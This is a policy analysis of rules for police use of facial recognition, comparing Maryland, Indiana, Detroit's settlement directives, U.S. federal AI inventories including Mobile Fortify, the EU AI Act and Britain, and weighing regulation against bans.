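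The list of crimes would probably have protected Kimberlee Williams. In a case about fraudulent withdrawals, Montgomery County police obtained a warrant for her arrest after a facial-recognition search with a still from a bank's security camera. Bank fraud is not on the list, so under the present law the police should not have run the search. She was arrested in 2021, three years before the statute, so her case doesn't show how well the statute works. In a letter to the county's police chief, the ACLU of Maryland (2026) called a match followed only by a visual comparison "categorically insufficient" for an arrest.

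### Indiana's rule on lineups

Indiana regulates the lineup, a step that Maryland left open. Under Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025), police who have used the software to identify a suspect may not hold a lineup without "other evidence, in addition to the use of facial recognition technology", that the suspect committed the crime. The law took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025), although Argueta and colleagues date it to 2026.

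The first draft of the Indiana General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 141* (2025) was stricter, requiring a basis "independent of" the technology. A Senate committee replaced those words with "in addition to". The change matters when the match leads police to the extra evidence. For example, a detective might get a man's name from the software and then find his old conviction for a similar crime. The conviction is in addition to the match but not independent of it, because the detective would not have looked at the record without the match. It is also weak evidence of who committed this crime.

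Even so, if officers had obeyed the rule, it would have prevented the lineups in the Woodruff and Dillon cases, because police had no evidence against either person except the match. It would not have helped Angela Lipps or Osorio. The detectives in their cases compared photographs themselves and went to a judge without a lineup, and Indiana's rule does not cover arrests.

The penalty for breaking the rule is also mild. The committee's version let a defendant tell the court about a breach to argue that the witness was mistaken, but it did not exclude the witness's choice from evidence. Legislators also left out a requirement that the person running the lineup not know who the suspect is, according to Sanford (2025) in *Indiana Passes First Eyewitness Identification Reform Bill*, written for the Innocence Project, which campaigned for the law.

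### What Detroit agreed to

The strictest American rules came from Robert Williams's lawsuit. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) contains the settlement and the attached police directives, which Detroit agreed to follow without admitting liability.

An officer in Detroit now has to pass several checks between a photograph and an arrest:

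1. He may request a search only for a homicide, sexual assault, robbery, aggravated assault or first-degree home invasion, and only with a still image. The unit that runs searches must refuse an image of unsuitable quality.
2. If an examiner finds a candidate, a second examiner and a supervisor must also sign.
3. The officer receives a report with the original probe image and any edited version, a list of the features that make the image unreliable, and the date of the candidate's photograph. The report warns him that any result is false if the culprit has no picture in the database.
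4. Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must make sure that reliable, independent evidence connects the suspect to the crime. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, and the officer who shows the pictures must not know which is the suspect.
5. Before an arrest or a warrant request, the officer needs further independent evidence, because a match and a lineup together are not enough. Two commanding officers must approve in writing, and the report on the match must go with any warrant request.

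The last requirement would have changed what judges knew in several of the earlier cases. The judge in Dillon's case read about a "93% match" but could not see how poor the probe image was. A Detroit judge should receive the probe image and a list of its faults.

The directives do not define "independent reliable evidence". They give phone data, DNA and a timeline as examples of other investigative methods, but they also list eyewitness testimony, and the problems in the earlier cases began with that kind of evidence. Supervisors therefore have to understand why a witness who recognises a face adds so little to a face match, which is one reason the settlement requires training.

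The table applies three of these rules to cases described earlier, assuming each rule had been in force and officers had followed it.

| Case | "Not the sole basis" | Indiana's lineup rule | Detroit's 2024 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | Police could say the lineup satisfied it | No lineup | No search for a shop theft; no lineup with someone who saw only the film |
| Porcha Woodruff | Police could say the lineup satisfied it | No lineup | Search allowed, but no lineup or arrest on the match |
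| Robert Dillon | Police could say the lineup satisfied it | No lineup | No search for this offence |
| Angela Lipps | Police could say the detective's comparison satisfied it | No effect | No search for bank fraud |

Detroit's rules would have prevented the search in three of the four cases. That protection comes from limiting the crimes for which police can run a search, not from better review of matches. Woodruff's case is the only one in the table that tests the rules on evidence.

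The settlement is also easier to enforce than an ordinary police policy. A federal court can enforce it until 28 June 2028, and until then the department may not propose weakening the new protections. After that date, the department could ask the city's Board of Police Commissioners to relax the rules. Officers who violate the directive commit major misconduct, for which the stated penalty is dismissal.

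### Detroit since the settlement

Detroit police have since almost stopped using the technology. They made 115 search requests in 2020, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news site. The 2025 figure was 91 per cent lower than the 2023 figure, which implies about 100 requests that year. The decline may have begun before the settlement. In August 2023, after the Woodruff case became public, the police chief announced that officers would need other evidence that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity to commit the crime", according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*.

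Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead, compared with 60 per cent in 2020. At the 2020 rate, nine searches would produce one lead or none only about 0.4 per cent of the time, so the drop is probably not due to chance. Examiners may be rejecting more candidates, or officers may be using the software only when everything else has failed. The department may also have counted a "possible match" more loosely in 2020 than it counts a lead now.

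The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) records no violations of the policy in the year to 28 December. This is weak evidence that officers will follow the policy, partly because the department counts its own violations, but mostly because the 2025 searches produced only one lead that officers could have misused. The figures show that strict rules can discourage searches, but not yet whether officers with a promising match and nothing else will wait for more evidence.

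The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how often facial recognition has led to an arrest or conviction. It has completed an audit, required by the settlement, of arrests and warrants that followed a facial-recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023. The auditors had to determine whether independent evidence supported each arrest, and the department had to notify the prosecutor where it didn't. The audit could show what share of these arrests rested on a match without independent evidence, which the national count of wrongful arrests can't show. When BridgeDetroit asked in March 2026, a spokesperson could not immediately supply a summary of the findings.

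### Adding reviewers

Before the settlement, Detroit's facial-recognition policy required three independent sign-offs, according to a police department statement quoted in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). Two analysts and a manager approved the match to Woodruff before police arrested her, so the department followed its rule on the number of reviewers, but the match was still false.

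How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether he makes his own comparison. In the hardest part of the Homeland Security test, volunteers accepted 67 per cent of true matches and 21 per cent of false ones. If two such reviewers judged separately and made unrelated errors, both would accept 45 per cent of the true matches (0.67 × 0.67) and 4.4 per cent of the false ones (0.21 × 0.21). A match that started with a 10 per cent chance of being right would have a 26 per cent chance after one reviewer accepted it and a 53 per cent chance after both did. If the second reviewer simply agreed with the first, the chance would stay at 26 per cent.

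Real reviewers would fall somewhere in between, because a close lookalike tends to fool both. Even at its best, with two independent reviewers, the rule would exclude more than half of the culprits that the software had found. That loss may be acceptable where a match leads straight to an arrest, but a detective who plans to check phone records first has less need of the rule.

Detroit's directive requires the second examiner to corroborate the lead but does not require them to judge the faces before learning the first examiner's choice. Maryland requires verification by only one trained person, and gave its public-safety department until 30 June 2026, almost 21 months after the law took effect, to develop the state training. The department also had to look into proficiency tests, but the statute doesn't require reviewers to pass one. Requiring a second person to judge blind and to have passed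 a test with close lookalikes would address more directly the errors that the experiments found.

### How "advisory" can reduce a federal agency's duties

An April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets rules for federal agencies' use of high-impact AI. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) quotes the memorandum's definition of high-impact AI as a system whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact and monitor it for harm. They must also train the people who use it, build in a fail-safe and let people appeal.

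OMB presumes that many uses in law enforcement, and many that involve biometrics, are high-impact. But agency officials can decide that a particular use isn't, and then these duties don't apply. If an agency describes a match as a lead that an officer will check, it can argue that the officer's judgement, not the match, is the principal basis for the arrest. The agency then doesn't have to test the software or offer an appeal, although those safeguards would help to show whether the officer's check works.

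DHS reasoned this way under an earlier memorandum with almost the same wording. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* found that the department often seemed to treat a tool as harmless to rights if a person reviewed its output. One example was a system that detects people near the border. An agent looks at each detection, but the purpose of a detection is to send agents to find and detain someone. The article points out that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor in the decision, not the main one. On that reading, a face match that determines whom an officer detains would count as high-impact no matter how many people had looked at it.

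In its January 2026 AI inventory, the Department of Homeland Security classed 51 active uses as high-impact and exempted another 46 that it had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). It exempted most of the 46 on the grounds that the technology only supported a decision.

Elite, the mapping app that ICE used in Oregon, is one of the exempted tools. DHS wrote that Elite's outputs are limited to address data and are not a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect individuals. An address doesn't establish anyone's immigration status, but it can determine which building officers visit and therefore whom they stop.

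### Mobile Fortify and the April deadline

DHS did not exempt Mobile Fortify, and its January inventory classed the app as high-impact for both ICE and CBP. That classification is hard to reconcile with describing the app's results as mere leads, although the department may just have left OMB's presumption in place.

ICE had not finished the safeguards that this classification required. In its entry for the app, DHS gave 20 May 2025 as the date it went into operation, but eight months later the department still listed pre-deployment testing as in progress. It gave the same status for the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, fail-safe, appeal process and arrangements for user feedback. Under operator training, the department wrote about monitoring protocols instead. ICE wrote that it had not trained, tested or evaluated the AI models itself, because CBP owned and ran them. But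 tests of the models alone would not show what ICE officers do after reading a result at the roadside.

OMB had told agencies to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not meet the minimum requirements by 3 April 2026. DHS published its updated AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had generally filled in the missing risk-management sections, but does not give the entries for Mobile Fortify. The department did not withdraw the app. If it had completed the safeguards by the deadline, it did not publish that until months later. If it hadn't, officers should have stopped using the app in April. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, asked what had happened between April and July to the tools with incomplete entries.

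Other changes in the July update show how an agency can avoid the duties. ICE moved a licence-plate reader, which DHS had reported as operational since September 2025, back to pilot status and deleted its entries on safeguards. Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are small and short. CBP decided that an identity app for travellers was not high-impact after all, gave no reason and deleted the safeguards it had previously described. The department also decided that a database that uses facial recognition to detect visa fraud was not a principal basis for any decision.

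### The department's own directive

An older DHS rule, Directive 026-11, issued in September 2023, applied to facial recognition across the department. It required testing for bias, barred officers from using the software's identification as the sole basis for law-enforcement or civil-enforcement action, and required human face examiners to review possible matches first. An ICE officer who scans someone in the street and reads the result alone could hardly meet the face-examiner requirement.

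Directive 026-11, the main document that set DHS's department-wide limits on face recognition, can no longer be relied on. WIRED reported in February 2026 that DHS had removed those limits before it approved Mobile Fortify. Even while the directive was in force, it would have been a weak protection for the person scanned, because an internal directive generally gives nobody a right to sue.

### The European Union's two-person rule

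The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for live facial recognition and for searches of stored images. Article 5(3) requires a court or an independent authority to approve each police use of live facial recognition in public places in advance. In urgent cases, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. The same paragraph forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output. These provisions have applied since February 2025.

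Article 26(10) covers later searches for a suspect in stored images. Police need authorisation in advance or within 48 hours, except for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. That exception appears to include the ordinary case of a still from a security camera. This article, too, forbids adverse decisions based solely on a match. But it has the same weakness as the American warnings, because it doesn't settle whether the match is still the sole basis once police have added a lineup.

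Article 14(5) is stricter and bars anyone from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. A manager who signs off a colleague's conclusion may not have made a separate check. But the two-person requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

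The exception is practical for live cameras, because two trained people can't always examine an alert before someone walks past. That reason is weak for a detective who has a stored image and several weeks to check it. A country that used the exception for all police searches would remove the check even where a mistake can put someone in jail. Article 14(5) also covers only remote identification, which the Act defines as identification without the person's active involvement, typically at a distance. A government could argue that scanning the face of someone standing in front of an officer with a phone isn't remote identification.

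None of this has been tested yet, because the EU has postponed the duties for these high-risk systems, including those in Articles 14(5) and 26(10), from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay does not cover Article 5's rules on live cameras.

### Britain's missing statute

Britain has no act of Parliament specifically on police facial recognition. Police in England and Wales rely on their common-law powers and must comply with human-rights, data-protection and equality law, as the Bridges judgment requires. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, has issued guidance on live cameras. From December 2025 to February 2026, the Home Office, the interior ministry, consulted on a new legal framework. A consultation doesn't bind the police, so for now someone they wrongly match has no statutory right to a second reviewer or to independent evidence before an arrest.

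### Regulation or a ban?

Supporters of regulated use argue that the known wrongful arrests happened because officers skipped ordinary detective work, and that rules can require them to do it. The Security Industry Association, a trade body whose members have an interest in the continued use of facial recognition, says in *Maryland Set to Enact Nation’s Strongest Regulations for Law Enforcement Use* (2024) that Maryland's statute had broad support. The Michigan State Police say that under a ban, examiners would have to analyse images by hand, which would slow investigations and put the public at greater risk.

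A ban would not end mistaken identifications either. Sanford reports that witnesses' mistakes contributed to 70 per cent of more than 375 wrongful convictions that DNA evidence overturned. Many of those convictions date from before police had this software. Without facial recognition, detectives would still look through booking photographs and show them to witnesses. A rule that requires evidence before a lineup also protects suspects police find this way, if it isn't limited to facial recognition.

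Supporters of bans reply that police have already promised effective checks, as Detroit's did before arresting Woodruff. The ACLU of Maryland counted more than 20 places with bans, including San Francisco, Austin and the state of Vermont, and agrees that police should not use the technology. It objects to errors, but also to surveillance that a second reviewer would not prevent, because even a perfectly accurate system would let the government follow people's movements and associations through recorded video.

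The ACLU negotiated Detroit's rules, although its *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls any police use of facial recognition "deeply problematic". The summary describes the new policies as the best in the nation for departments that insist on using it. Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer, told BridgeDetroit that he was glad searches had fallen but that the number should be zero.

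Bans depend on officers' honesty as much as regulations do. Officers in Austin and San Francisco got around their cities' bans by asking neighbouring forces to run searches. A ban is simpler to apply, since a supervisor only has to find out whether a search took place, not whether the evidence that followed was independent. But a ban gives officers more reason to hide a search, and a person arrested after a hidden search can't challenge it.

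The choice also depends on how much a department would lose under a ban. At its 2025 rate, Detroit would lose about one lead a year. How much that matters depends on whether the lead would have helped solve a serious crime such as a murder, and the department hasn't published what happened to the 2025 lead. A department that makes hundreds of searches a year under weaker rules would lose more leads, but it would also be more likely to arrest the wrong person if it kept searching.

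Detroit's rules would be hard to transfer to an immigration stop, which may lead to an arrest within minutes, before anyone has had time to collect independent evidence for a supervisor to review. A coalition led by EPIC (2025) called for an immediate end to ICE's use of facial recognition in the field and didn't propose better checks. Detroit's directive likewise bars the city's officers from using facial recognition on mobile devices or to assess anyone's immigration status.
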